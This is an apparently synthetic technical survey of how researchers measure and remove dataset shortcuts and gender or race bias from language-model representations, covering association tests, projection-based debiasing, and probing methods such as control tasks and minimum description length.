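# Removing known biases from the latent representations of language models, and measuring what remains

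## Latent representations, known biases and the data used to study them

Debiasing a language model's representations means changing the vectors the model computes for a text so that they carry less information about a feature the model should not rely on. The feature may be a quirk of the training data, such as how many words two sentences share, or an attribute of a person, such as gender or race. Researchers hope that a model without this information will handle unfamiliar text better or treat people more fairly. Whether it does depends a good deal on what "bias in a representation" means, and researchers use the phrase for several different things.

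### From text to vector to prediction

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and at each layer it recomputes every token's vector using the vectors of other tokens. As a result, "bank" gets a different vector in a text about rivers than in a text about loans. The vectors at any layer are called latent representations because they lie between the input and the output, where a user does not see them.

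Most experiments need one vector for a whole text. Most of the older studies use BERT, a model Google released in 2018, and the usual choice with BERT is the last-layer vector of a marker token at the start of the input. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) used that vector for BERT and averaged the token vectors for three models that generate text. Each text's vector had 768 numbers for BERT and GPT-2, 2,048 for a small Llama model and 4,096 for a DeepSeek model.

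To make the model do a particular job, engineers attach a classification head, a small network that turns the representation into a score for each possible label. Fine-tuning then trains the model and the head together on labelled examples, so the representations themselves shift towards the task. The cheaper alternative is to freeze the model and train only the head. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, write the whole classifier as one function applied after another:

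f(x) = F(R(x))

Here x is the text, R maps it to a representation z, and the head F maps z to a label. In the simplest case, F multiplies z by a matrix of weights, adds a constant and converts the resulting scores into probabilities. The model can be split into R and F after any layer, and every later layer then belongs to F.

The case for working on representations is that the head F receives only z. If z is statistically independent of a person's gender, so is every prediction that any head could make from z, and nobody needs to inspect the head. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018), which calls the part that produces z an encoder and the head a classifier, starts from this inference. However, finding gender in z does not show that it affected any prediction, because the head may give it no weight.

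### Two kinds of known bias

A known bias is a feature that someone has named in advance as one the model should not rely on. The two kinds are dataset shortcuts and protected attributes.

A dataset shortcut is a surface feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. The standard examples come from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), with the labels entailment, contradiction and neutral. A model can often be right by answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. This rule works for the premise "The banker near the judge saw the actor" and the hypothesis "The banker saw the actor", but not for "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors". McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158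 training examples in MultiNLI, a standard dataset for the task, where the rule gives the right answer and only 261 where it gives the wrong one. Those 261 are weak counter-evidence, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, and a model could handle them with another shortcut. Negation in the hypothesis is also a shortcut, since a hypothesis that contains "nobody" or "no" is disproportionately likely to be labelled "contradiction".

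Mendelson and Belinkov define both shortcuts as yes-or-no properties of a sentence pair. A pair has overlap if the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, in any order, and it has negation if the hypothesis contains one of 27 negative words. These definitions are crude (a double negative still counts as negation), but they give every example a bias label, and methods for measuring or removing a known bias usually start from such a label.

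A protected attribute, such as gender, is a property of a person that should not influence a decision. In short professional biographies, gender correlates with profession. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) trained classifiers to predict people's occupations from these biographies. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. A classifier working from the words in each biography recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, so women made up only 11.6% of the surgeons it identified correctly. A recruiter who relied on it would choose from a pool with a smaller share of women than the biographies contain.

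The two kinds of bias are objectionable for different reasons. A shortcut is a mistake about the task, so a model that stops using it should do better on new data. Gender, however, may predict profession well in new data too. The reason to exclude it is moral or legal, and excluding it can reduce accuracy even when the method works as intended.

### The datasets

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Bias to remove | Where the bias shows |
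|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, MultiNLI | Entailment, contradiction or neutral | Word overlap; negation words in the hypothesis | HANS; hard subsets |
| FEVER | Whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does neither | Negation words in the claim | FEVER-Symmetric |
| Bias in Bios | One of 28 occupations | Gender | Gap between men and women in correct predictions |
| DIAL | A tweet's sentiment, or whether it mentions another user | Race, inferred from dialect | Recovery of the race label; gap in predictions |
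| WinoBias | Which of two occupations a pronoun refers to | The link between gender and occupation | Gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences |

SNLI contains about 570,000 sentence pairs, and MultiNLI contains about 430,000 drawn from several genres. Both contain shortcuts because crowd workers, who were given a premise and had to invent one hypothesis for each label, fell into habits such as adding a negation to make a contradiction. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It reached 67% accuracy on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI, compared with roughly 35% for always guessing the most common label. The test examples it got wrong form the hard subsets. The best of the three full models they retrained scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, 93.4% on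 the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. Gururangan and colleagues point out that the hard subsets still contain shortcuts. Removing the contradictions that contain "no", for example, makes the word point towards the other two labels.

HANS is a challenge set, meaning test data built so that relying on a given shortcut gives wrong answers. McCoy and colleagues generated its 30,000 sentence pairs from templates. Some pairs share only words; in others the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, or a complete grammatical unit of it. Assuming entailment from this overlap gives the right answer for only half the pairs. BERT, after fine-tuning on MultiNLI, scored 84.1% on the MultiNLI test set, but on HANS it almost always answered "entailment". On pairs that swapped subject and object, its accuracy was 0%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Crowd workers also found HANS harder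 than MultiNLI, scoring 76%, but they did about equally well on both labels, so difficulty alone does not explain why BERT's errors were concentrated on one label.

The 84.1% is in-distribution accuracy, the share of correct answers on held-out examples from the same source as the training data. A shortcut that works on the training data also works on these examples, so this accuracy cannot show whether a model relies on it. Accuracy on HANS is out-of-distribution accuracy, because the test examples come from a different source in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. However, a good score on a challenge set can reflect familiarity with its templates. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, nearly all their models did very well on HANS, but what they learned carried over only partly to sentence types missing from the added examples.

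In the fact-checking dataset FEVER, the wording of a claim can help predict its label. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, had annotators write claims from Wikipedia sentences and then alter them, which produced 185,445 claims. In trials, most annotators struggled to negate a claim except by adding "not", so the team redesigned the interface to discourage this. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, found that 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in the training data were still in claims labelled "refutes". Their BERT classifier reached 61.7% accuracy from the claim alone, against 33.3% for guessing.

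Their remedy was FEVER-Symmetric. They took 239 claim-evidence pairs and, for each, wrote a second pair with the same label but the contrary fact. Swapping the evidence between the two pairs gives two more with the opposite label, for 956 in all. Every claim appears once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it, so the claim alone does not predict the label. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on ordinary FEVER pairs with these two labels to 58.3% on the new pairs.

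Bias in Bios is also the name of a dataset of 397,340 English biographies from a public web archive. Each biography's opening sentence names the person's occupation, and a classifier has to predict it from the rest. De-Arteaga and colleagues inferred gender from the pronouns and treated it as binary, which they acknowledge is a simplification. They also tried deleting first names and gendered pronouns, but a neural network still predicted gender correctly 68.2% of the time on a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. Words such as "husband" and "women" remained, along with many weaker signals of gender, and deleting every word that correlates with gender would leave little text to classify.

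The race labels in DIAL are inferred from dialect rather than reported by users. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, collected 59.2 million tweets with location data. They matched each tweet to a small census area, averaged the racial make-up of the areas each user tweeted from, and fitted a statistical model that links those averages to the words people used. They call the census figures a "rough proxy" and warn that not all African-Americans speak African-American English and that not all its speakers are African-American. Elazar and Goldberg kept tweets that the model assigned to African-American or Standard American English with more than 80% confidence, and used the two dialects as stand-ins for Black and white authors. "Removing race" from DIAL therefore means removing a dialect signal, which is unusually easy to find because the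 labels partly derive from the tweets' wording.

Both tasks in DIAL use labels taken from the tweets themselves, with emojis determining the sentiment label and user mentions determining the mention label. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) deleted both from the text before training. They also balanced their data, so guessing race gives 50% accuracy. In the sentiment data that Akbari and colleagues (2026) describe, 63% of tweets are in Standard American English, so a classifier that recovers race 63% of the time does no better than one that always picks the majority group. The same accuracy on the 2018 data would be 13 points above chance.

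WinoBias, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a test dataset. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) describes its 3,160 sentences, each with a pronoun that refers to one of two occupations, as in this invented example: "The carpenter phoned the nurse because she needed an invoice." Half the sentences are ambiguous, while in the rest the grammar shows which occupation the pronoun refers to. Pairings of pronoun and occupation are classed as stereotypical or not using US labour statistics. Sivakumar and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B a few worked examples and tested it on the unambiguous half. It chose the right occupation 99.6% of the time when the answer fitted the stereotype and 94.1% when it did not. Removing this bias means removing the association between gender and occupation while leaving the model able to use the pronoun.

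### Four questions about a biased representation

A bias is encoded in the representation z if the two are statistically dependent. Researchers usually check this with a probe, a classifier trained on frozen representations to predict the bias. Elazar and Goldberg trained a small recurrent network on sentiment, using tweets balanced for race, and could still recover the race label from its representations 64.5% of the time. This criterion is easy to meet, since even a model that handles natural language inference properly should represent which words two sentences share.

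Representations differ in how easily a bias can be extracted from them. A simple probe may recover the bias from one representation after a few hundred examples, while another may require a large network and plenty of data. Mendelson and Belinkov found that a bias can become easier to extract even as a model's behaviour becomes less biased. They trained BERT models on MultiNLI with methods meant to discourage the overlap shortcut. The models did better on HANS, but overlap became easier to extract from their representations.

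The presence of information in a model's representations does not show that the model uses it. McCoy and colleagues cite evidence that BERT distinguishes subjects from objects, yet their fine-tuned BERT scored 0% when the two were swapped. The model very probably had the information but did not use it. Testing whether a model uses a bias requires an intervention that changes the bias and holds everything else fixed, so that any effect on the output can be observed. When De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from the biographies and swapped the gendered pronouns, 4.6% of their neural network's predictions changed.

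A model can use gender without treating men and women differently overall, so evidence that it uses gender does not establish that its decisions change in a way that matters. The same network, when trained without names and pronouns, put attention weight on the word "women" even for occupations where it recognised both sexes about equally well. Attention weights are only loose evidence that a model uses a word, but the distinction between using gender and treating men and women differently does not depend on them.

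Intrinsic bias is measured in the model itself, apart from any application, while extrinsic bias is measured in the predictions or decisions the model makes on a task. Each term covers several measures, and studies that compare the two have often used unrelated measures for intrinsic and extrinsic bias. Most earlier work on BERT-like models found that intrinsic bias was a poor predictor of extrinsic bias after fine-tuning. Sivakumar and colleagues applied the same score to both in Llama, Falcon and Mistral models and found correlations of at least 0.94 across occupations. But their intrinsic measure is the probability the model gives to each occupation as a continuation of a WinoBias sentence. This measure uses no vectors, so the result does not show that bias in a representation predicts bias in decisions.

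## Bias as distance and direction between vectors

The oldest way to measure bias in vectors is geometric. If the vectors for women's names lie closer to the vector for "family" than the vectors for men's names do, the difference counts as bias. Researchers developed this approach on word embeddings such as word2vec and GloVe, which give each word the same vector in every context. These vectors are computed from how often words occur near each other in a large body of text, so words with similar contexts get similar vectors. Similarity usually means the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

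### The Word Embedding Association Test

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) models its Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) on the Implicit Association Test from psychology, which measures how fast people pair concepts. People are much quicker, for example, to label flowers pleasant and insects unpleasant than the reverse. WEAT, which appeared in *Science* in 2017, replaces reaction times with the cosines between word vectors.

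The test needs two equally long lists of target words, X and Y, and two lists of attribute words, A and B. The association of a single word w is

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

and the effect size compares the two target lists:

d = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / [standard deviation of s over X and Y together]

Suppose X is "engineer" and "programmer", Y is "nurse" and "librarian", A is "he" and "man", and B is "she" and "woman". With invented cosines, the calculation looks like this:

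| Word | he | man | she | woman | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| programmer | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| nurse | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.38 | −0.18 |
| librarian | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.28 | −0.06 |

The mean association is 0.12 for X and −0.12 for Y, a difference of 0.24. The standard deviation of the four values is 0.128, so d is about 1.87. The maximum is 2, which occurs when all the words in X share one value and all the words in Y share another.

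A permutation test then divides the target words into two equal lists in every possible way, to check whether chance could explain the result. With two words per list, there are only six divisions. The original division gives the largest difference, but a random division would match it one time in six, so the result is not significant despite its very large effect size. With eight words per list, there are 12,870 divisions.

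A high effect size d means that the two lists separate cleanly, but the words may still lean only slightly towards one gender. If every association in the table were a tenth as large, d would still be 1.87, because the standard deviation would shrink in proportion.

In GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found that flower words were closer to pleasant words and insect words to unpleasant ones, with an effect size of 1.50. European-American names were closer to pleasant words than African-American names were (1.41), and men's names were closer to career words and women's names to family words (1.81). The human version of the career test gave 0.72, but the two numbers are not comparable because WEAT's "subjects" are words, not people. In a related test, the association of 50 occupation words with female terms correlated at 0.90 with women's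 actual share of those jobs, so some of what the method counts as bias is accurate information about the labour market. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

### From words to sentences

BERT and later models have no single vector for a word, so WEAT cannot be applied to them directly. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduces the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which puts each word into simple templates, giving sentences such as "This is Katie." and "Adam is there.", and applies the WEAT formula to the sentence vectors. The templates are "semantically bleached", meaning that they should add almost no meaning to the word.

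These tests probably missed associations in BERT. Its effect size on the sentence version of the career and family test was 0.08, compared with 1.74 for averaged GloVe vectors, which suggests almost no bias. But its effect size on the single-word version of the flowers and insects test was also small (0.22) and not significant, and it is hard to believe that BERT had learned so little about flowers and insects.

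SEAT also gave inconsistent results on similar tests. For BERT, the association of gender with maths and arts had a p-value of 0.00001, while the almost identical test with science and arts gave 0.14. May and colleagues also ran three tests of racial association on ELMo, an earlier model. The word lists got shorter from test to test, which should have weakened the evidence, yet the p-value fell from 1 to 0.0001. They concluded that SEAT can show that bias is present but not that it is absent. They suspected that the templates carried more meaning than intended or that cosine was the wrong measure for these models.

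Later work supports the doubt about cosine. *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations* (2026) notes that several studies have found cosine unreliable for vectors that depend on context. These vectors are anisotropic, meaning they crowd into a narrow range of directions, so even unrelated texts can look similar. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) proposes whitening the vectors before the test, using a linear transformation to even out their spread.

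These problems matter for anyone who uses SEAT to judge a removal method. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) reports that SEAT found no significant bias in a debiased BERT on four of six test sets. The paper interprets this as a sign that SEAT is a poor measure for BERT, which is more careful than concluding that the model is unbiased.

### The gender direction and removal by projection

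WEAT measures bias but does not provide a way to reduce it. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues looked for a direction in the vector space that corresponds to gender. They subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she", did the same for nine other pairs such as "woman" and "man", and computed the direction along which the ten differences varied most. This direction accounted for most of the variation. The gender direction g is this direction scaled to length 1.

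The dot product w·g measures how far a word leans towards one gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked this idea on occupation words, using the simpler difference between "she" and "he", and found a moderate rank correlation (0.51) with crowd workers' ratings of stereotypes. To remove the lean, one subtracts it:

w′ = w − (w·g)g

Since g has length 1, w′·g is 0. For example, if g = (1, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8), then w′ = (0, 0.8), which the method rescales to (0, 1).

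Bolukbasi and colleagues applied this to words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", but kept the gender in words such as "mother". A second step adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word, such as "babysit", was equally close to both. Most crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 she–he analogies stereotypical before debiasing and 6% afterwards. Scores on three standard tests of embedding quality changed by at most 0.4 points.

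### Why the gender information survived

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examined these "hard-debiased" vectors and a second set, GN-GloVe. GN-GloVe comes from a 2018 method that trains new vectors with most of the gender information in the last coordinate, which users can drop. Gonen and Goldberg left out words that are gendered by definition and labelled the rest male or female by their lean in the original, biased vectors. They then looked for traces of those labels in the debiased vectors.

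The first test used a standard algorithm to sort the vectors of the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words into two clusters, without the labels. The second used a classifier that can draw curved boundaries, trained on 1,000 strongly leaning words and tested on 4,000 others. Random guessing would give about 50% accuracy in both tests. A third measure was the correlation between a word's original lean and the number of its nearest neighbours that had originally leaned male.

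| Test | Original word2vec | Hard-debiased | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match the gender labels | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy on new words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation of lean with neighbours, whole vocabulary | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Correlation of lean with neighbours, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

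WEAT also still found significant associations between gendered names and family, arts, maths and science words in both sets of vectors.

Projecting out the gender direction g barely changes the similarity between words. Take two words with a cosine of 0.50, each with a projection of 0.2 on g, well above the average of 0.08 that Bolukbasi and colleagues found for occupations. After removal, their cosine is (0.50 − 0.04) / 0.96, or 0.48. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", so its neighbours still reflect the stereotype. The method scores perfectly on its own metric, w·g, because it sets w·g to zero. The other 299 dimensions keep whatever correlates with gender. Later methods repeat the projection with newly learned directions until a linear classifier can no longer predict gender.

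Bolukbasi and colleagues had identified part of this problem, which they called indirect bias. They attributed 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to gender, and their method moved "receptionist" down the list of occupations nearest to "softball". But they had no ground truth for such effects and did not measure them across the vocabulary.

The clustering result is slightly weaker evidence of remaining bias than it seems, because some clustering by gender would survive any removal that preserved meaning. The most female-leaning words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male-leaning included "rookie" and "training camp". Words about sport should stay together even in an ideal embedding. The clustering still matters when screening job applicants. Gonen and Goldberg worry that a classifier could learn to favour some male-leaning words and generalise to others,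 and their own classifier did generalise to thousands of words it had not seen.

### Templates, seed words and pooling

A similarity score also depends on choices unrelated to the model, such as the sentence template in which a word is placed. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) reasoned that two versions of a measure should at least agree on which professions show more gender bias. They drew 20 random sets of ten professions, scored each set with SEAT and compared the results across templates. The correlations between supposedly neutral templates were weak and sometimes negative. Scores from "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there" had a slight negative correlation, even though the two templates contain the same words.

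The scores also depended on pooling, the method of getting one vector from a sentence. Scores from BERT's marker token agreed poorly with those from the other methods. Using the target word's vector gave more stable results across templates. Delobelle and colleagues advised researchers to avoid embedding-based measures where they can, and to test fairness on the tasks a model performs.

The choice of seed words, the lists that stand for a group or concept, can determine whether a test finds bias. For two of their three WEAT tests, Gonen and Goldberg replaced words such as "girl" and "her" with first names, because the debiasing methods handle explicitly gendered words well. A researcher using the original lists might have reported that the bias was gone.

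### Comparing two versions of a model

Developers often want to know whether fine-tuning has made a model more biased. SEAT is poorly suited to this, because fine-tuning also reshapes the vector space, and a change in the score may reflect the new geometry alone. Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, avoid comparing the raw vectors. They describe each sentence by its cosines with 1,000 fixed anchor sentences:

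r(x) = [cos(e(x), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(a₁₀₀₀))]

Here e(x) is the average of the token vectors at the last layer. Both models process the same anchors, so each number in r(x) has the same meaning in both.

For each social group, the method uses 50 neutral sentences, such as one saying that members of the group go to the park. The bias B is their average distance from 100 negative sentences minus their average distance from 100 positive ones, with all distances measured between the r(x) vectors. The bias shift ΔB is B in the fine-tuned model minus B in the original. A negative shift means the group has moved towards the negative sentences.

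Jeliński and colleagues fine-tuned Llama, Mistral and Gemma models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on harmless and on harmful data, then blended the weights to get versions in between. They used both full fine-tuning and LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. They compared ΔB with changes in the models' outputs on three benchmarks of stereotyping, harmful answers and toxicity. ΔB correlated significantly with output bias in 15 of the 18 settings, and the strongest correlation was −0.84.

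On Llama, the method also distinguished cases of increased bias from other cases better than SEAT did on the harmfulness and stereotype benchmarks. Its probability of ranking a random case of increased bias above a random case without it was 0.96 on the harmfulness benchmark and 0.95 on the stereotype benchmark, compared with 0.78 and 0.75 for SEAT. Neither method was consistently better on the toxicity benchmark.

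Rewording the templates barely changed these results, and other pooling methods lowered them only moderately. This is progress on the instability that Delobelle and colleagues found, but the test was easier because the versions of the model behaved very differently, whereas Delobelle and colleagues compared small sets of professions.

A ΔB near zero does not guarantee that a model's bias is unchanged. Jeliński and colleagues trained 21 more Llama models on mixtures of harmless and harmful data. Average ΔB was 0.270 with no harmful data and −0.018 with 10%, and it changed little as the share rose to 90%. At 70% it was 0.002, which looks like no change from the original model, although the stereotype score had risen by 0.659. An auditor comparing only those two models would have missed the problem. The measure works better for sorting several versions of a model than for ruling out added bias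 in one of them. Even the sorting failed for Gemma in one control, where two versions trained on the same data differed more than two trained on different data.

### What a high or low score supports

A high WEAT score is evidence only that the association exists for the tested words in the tested vectors. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a study of hiring, uses WEAT to compare job postings in "agentic" language, which stresses qualities such as assertiveness, with postings in "communal" language, which stresses qualities such as cooperation. In the Gemma and Qwen3 embedding models, the agentic postings were closer to male terms, with effect sizes from 1.01 to 1.45. The study treats these scores only as indirect support because its hiring experiments used chat models, not these embedding models.

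A bias score could be low because the bias is absent, because the word lists don't cover it, because cosine similarity can't detect it, or because someone removed the one direction being measured. Gonen and Goldberg could distinguish these cases because they trained a classifier to find any gender information that remained in the vectors, without specifying in advance where it would be.

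## Bias as information a probe can extract

Researchers can use a probe to run Gonen and Goldberg's classifier test on the representations of whole texts. The probe's success suggests how much of the bias the representations contain, but it also depends on the type of probe, the amount of training data and what counts as chance.

### Building a probing dataset

A probing dataset is a set of pairs, each made up of a text's representation and a label for the bias. Mendelson and Belinkov write it as

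D = {(R(x), P(x)) for every text x}

where R(x) is the representation and P(x) is the label, which is 1 if the sentence pair has the property and 0 otherwise. A short program can check each pair for overlap or for one of the 27 negative words, so nobody has to annotate anything. The premise "The banker near the judge saw the actor" with the hypothesis "The banker saw the actor" gets a 1 for overlap and a 0 for negation. BERT turns the two sentences into a single vector, and the probe receives only that vector.

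Most sentence pairs have neither property, so a probe could score well by always answering 0. To prevent this, Mendelson and Belinkov keep every pair that has the property and draw an equal number from the rest. Guessing then gives 50% accuracy, however common the shortcut was in the original data. This makes the dataset much smaller. For overlap in MultiNLI, only 18,542 training examples and 464 test examples remain, so test accuracy is uncertain by a few percentage points.

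Balancing the bias label leaves other imbalances in place. For example, pairs with overlap are more often cases of entailment, so a probe might detect entailment instead of overlap. Mendelson and Belinkov also built probing datasets from one task label at a time and saw the same trends.

### Why accuracy alone misleads

Mendelson and Belinkov used a linear probe to recover lexical overlap from BERT's representations. The probe's accuracy was 88.8% after BERT was fine-tuned on MultiNLI, 77.4% before fine-tuning, and 59.7% when BERT's weights were random. A random network has learned nothing about language, but its output depends on its input, so a probe can still detect traces of the words.

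On some tasks, training the model hardly changes the probe's accuracy. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, predicted each word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an older model. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer reached 97.2% accuracy. When they kept ELMo's basic word vectors but left the network above them untrained, the probe reached 96.3%.

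A probe may score well because it has memorised the tags of individual words. Most words usually have the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify a word can often give the tag it saw with that word in training. Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks to measure how well a probe can do this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept in every sentence, so a probe can learn the tags only by memorising each word's tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

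| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the random one, so its extra capacity went almost entirely into memorising.

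Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that selectivity wrongly penalises probes for memorising, since knowing a language involves a good deal of it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy dropped substantially when the vectors came from a random model. The control score therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, which undermines its use as a measure of the probe alone. Control tasks also need items that recur, as words do. Sentence pairs rarely recur, so a probe trained on random labels for whole pairs would do no better than chance on new ones. For a bias such as overlap, the untrained encoder is the more practical control.

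### Counting bits instead of errors

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the representations x₁ to xₙ, but only Alice has the labels y₁ to yₙ, which she must send to Bob in as few bits as possible. The more regular the relation between representations and labels, the fewer bits she needs.

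If Alice ignores the representations, she can use a uniform code, which takes log₂K bits per label for K possible labels, or one bit for a yes-or-no label.

Now suppose that Alice and Bob share a trained probe. Sending a label then takes −log₂p bits, where p is the probability the probe gave that label. That is 0.15 bits for a probability of 0.9, one bit for 0.5 and 3.3 bits for 0.1. The total over all the labels is the cross-entropy loss that engineers minimise when they train a classifier.

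Bob does not have the trained probe, however, and sending him its weights would take many bits. The online code avoids this. Alice and Bob agree on an untrained probe and a training procedure, and Alice sends a first small block of labels with the uniform code. Both train the probe on that block and get identical results, so Alice can use the trained probe to encode the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total length is

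L_online = t₁ log₂K − Σᵢ Σⱼ log₂ pᵢ(yⱼ | xⱼ)

Here tᵢ is the number of labels sent by the end of block i, and pᵢ is the probe trained on those labels. The inner sum runs over the labels in the next block, from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁. Every probe is therefore tested on labels it has not seen, and the code is longer if the probes learn slowly.

Compression is the length of the uniform code divided by the length of the online code:

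C = n log₂K / L_online

For example, 1,000 balanced yes-or-no labels take 1,000 bits under the uniform code. If the probe's code takes 312 bits, compression is 1,000 / 312, or 3.2. The table uses invented figures to show how the 312-bit total could arise for a representation A, and compares it with a representation B from which the probe learns more slowly.

| Labels sent | Labels the probe has trained on | Bits with A | Bits with B |
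|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 51–100 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 60 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 70 | 140 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 68 | 160 |
| 801–1,000 | 800 | 24 | 24 |
| Total | | 312 | 514 |
| Compression | | 3.2 | 1.9 |

By the last block, the probe reaches 0.12 bits per label on both representations, and its accuracy could be identical. The bias is still easier to extract from A, because the probe needed fewer examples to reach that level.

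Voita and Titov found a case in which accuracy was misleading. On ELMo's lowest layer, a probe with two hidden layers reached 96.3% on the random tags and 93.7% on the real parts of speech, although the online code needed 302,000 bits for the random tags and 173,000 for the real ones. They repeated the comparison with ten probe settings. Accuracy was higher on the random task in eight of them, but the random task never had the shorter code.

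Compression usually rises with the amount of data, so compression figures from different datasets are not comparable. If Alice sent another 1,000 labels with representation A, still at 0.12 bits each, the total would be 432 bits and compression would rise to 4.6, even though the representation had not changed.

The compression reported for the random encoder also looks too high. For overlap in MultiNLI, Mendelson and Belinkov report a compression of 1.4 for the random encoder, 1.9 for pretrained BERT and 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning. But a probe that is right 59.7% of the time can save at most about a fifth of the bits, a compression of about 1.2. The likely explanation is that one code length used natural logarithms and the other used base 2, which would turn a true value of 1 into 1.44. This would inflate every figure by the same factor, so comparisons between the models still hold. The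 random encoder's 1.4 is the sensible baseline for them.

### Mutual information and usable information

Mutual information is the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. For a bias label B and a representation Z, it is

I(B; Z) = H(B) − H(B | Z)

H(B) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(B | Z) is the uncertainty left for an ideal observer who knows Z. For a balanced yes-or-no label, H(B) is one bit. No probe can have a lower expected loss than this ideal observer, so H(B) minus a probe's loss on new data is a lower bound on the mutual information. In the invented example, the last probe has a loss of 0.12 bits per label, so the representation contains at least 0.88 bits about the bias.

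Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the strongest probe they can train, since it gives the tightest bound. Their advice seems opposite to Hewitt and Liang's because the two papers address different questions. A strong probe is right for testing whether the information is present, while a probe's selectivity helps show whether its accuracy reflects structure in the representation.

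Mutual information is of little use for comparing layers, because a layer that discards nothing cannot change it. If a layer g turns Z into g(Z), then I(B; g(Z)) is at most I(B; Z), because processing cannot add information. If g is invertible, applying its inverse recovers Z, so by the same rule I(B; Z) is at most I(B; g(Z)), and the two are equal.

Pimentel and colleagues applied this argument to BERT as a whole. They assumed that no two sentences produce the same vectors, in which case BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about any property as the sentence does. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved this assumption for transformer language models, which include most current models. They also ran billions of tests on six models and never found two texts with the same vectors. The proof covers the whole sequence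 of vectors that a model computes for a text, so it does not guarantee that a single averaged vector keeps all the information. But if a biography reveals someone's gender, the full set of vectors does too, even in a model with random weights. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that the difficulty is computing the answer efficiently.

An invertible layer can make a bias much easier to extract. Suppose the representation is two independent numbers, a and b, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the bias label is "yes" when they are equal and "no" otherwise. A linear probe can do no better than guessing, which gives a loss of one bit, because each number on its own is unrelated to the label. Now suppose a layer replaces (a, b) with (a, ab). This is invertible, because multiplying the two new numbers gives back b. The mutual information between the representation and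 the label is one bit before and after the layer, but a linear probe can now predict the label perfectly, because the second number is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no".

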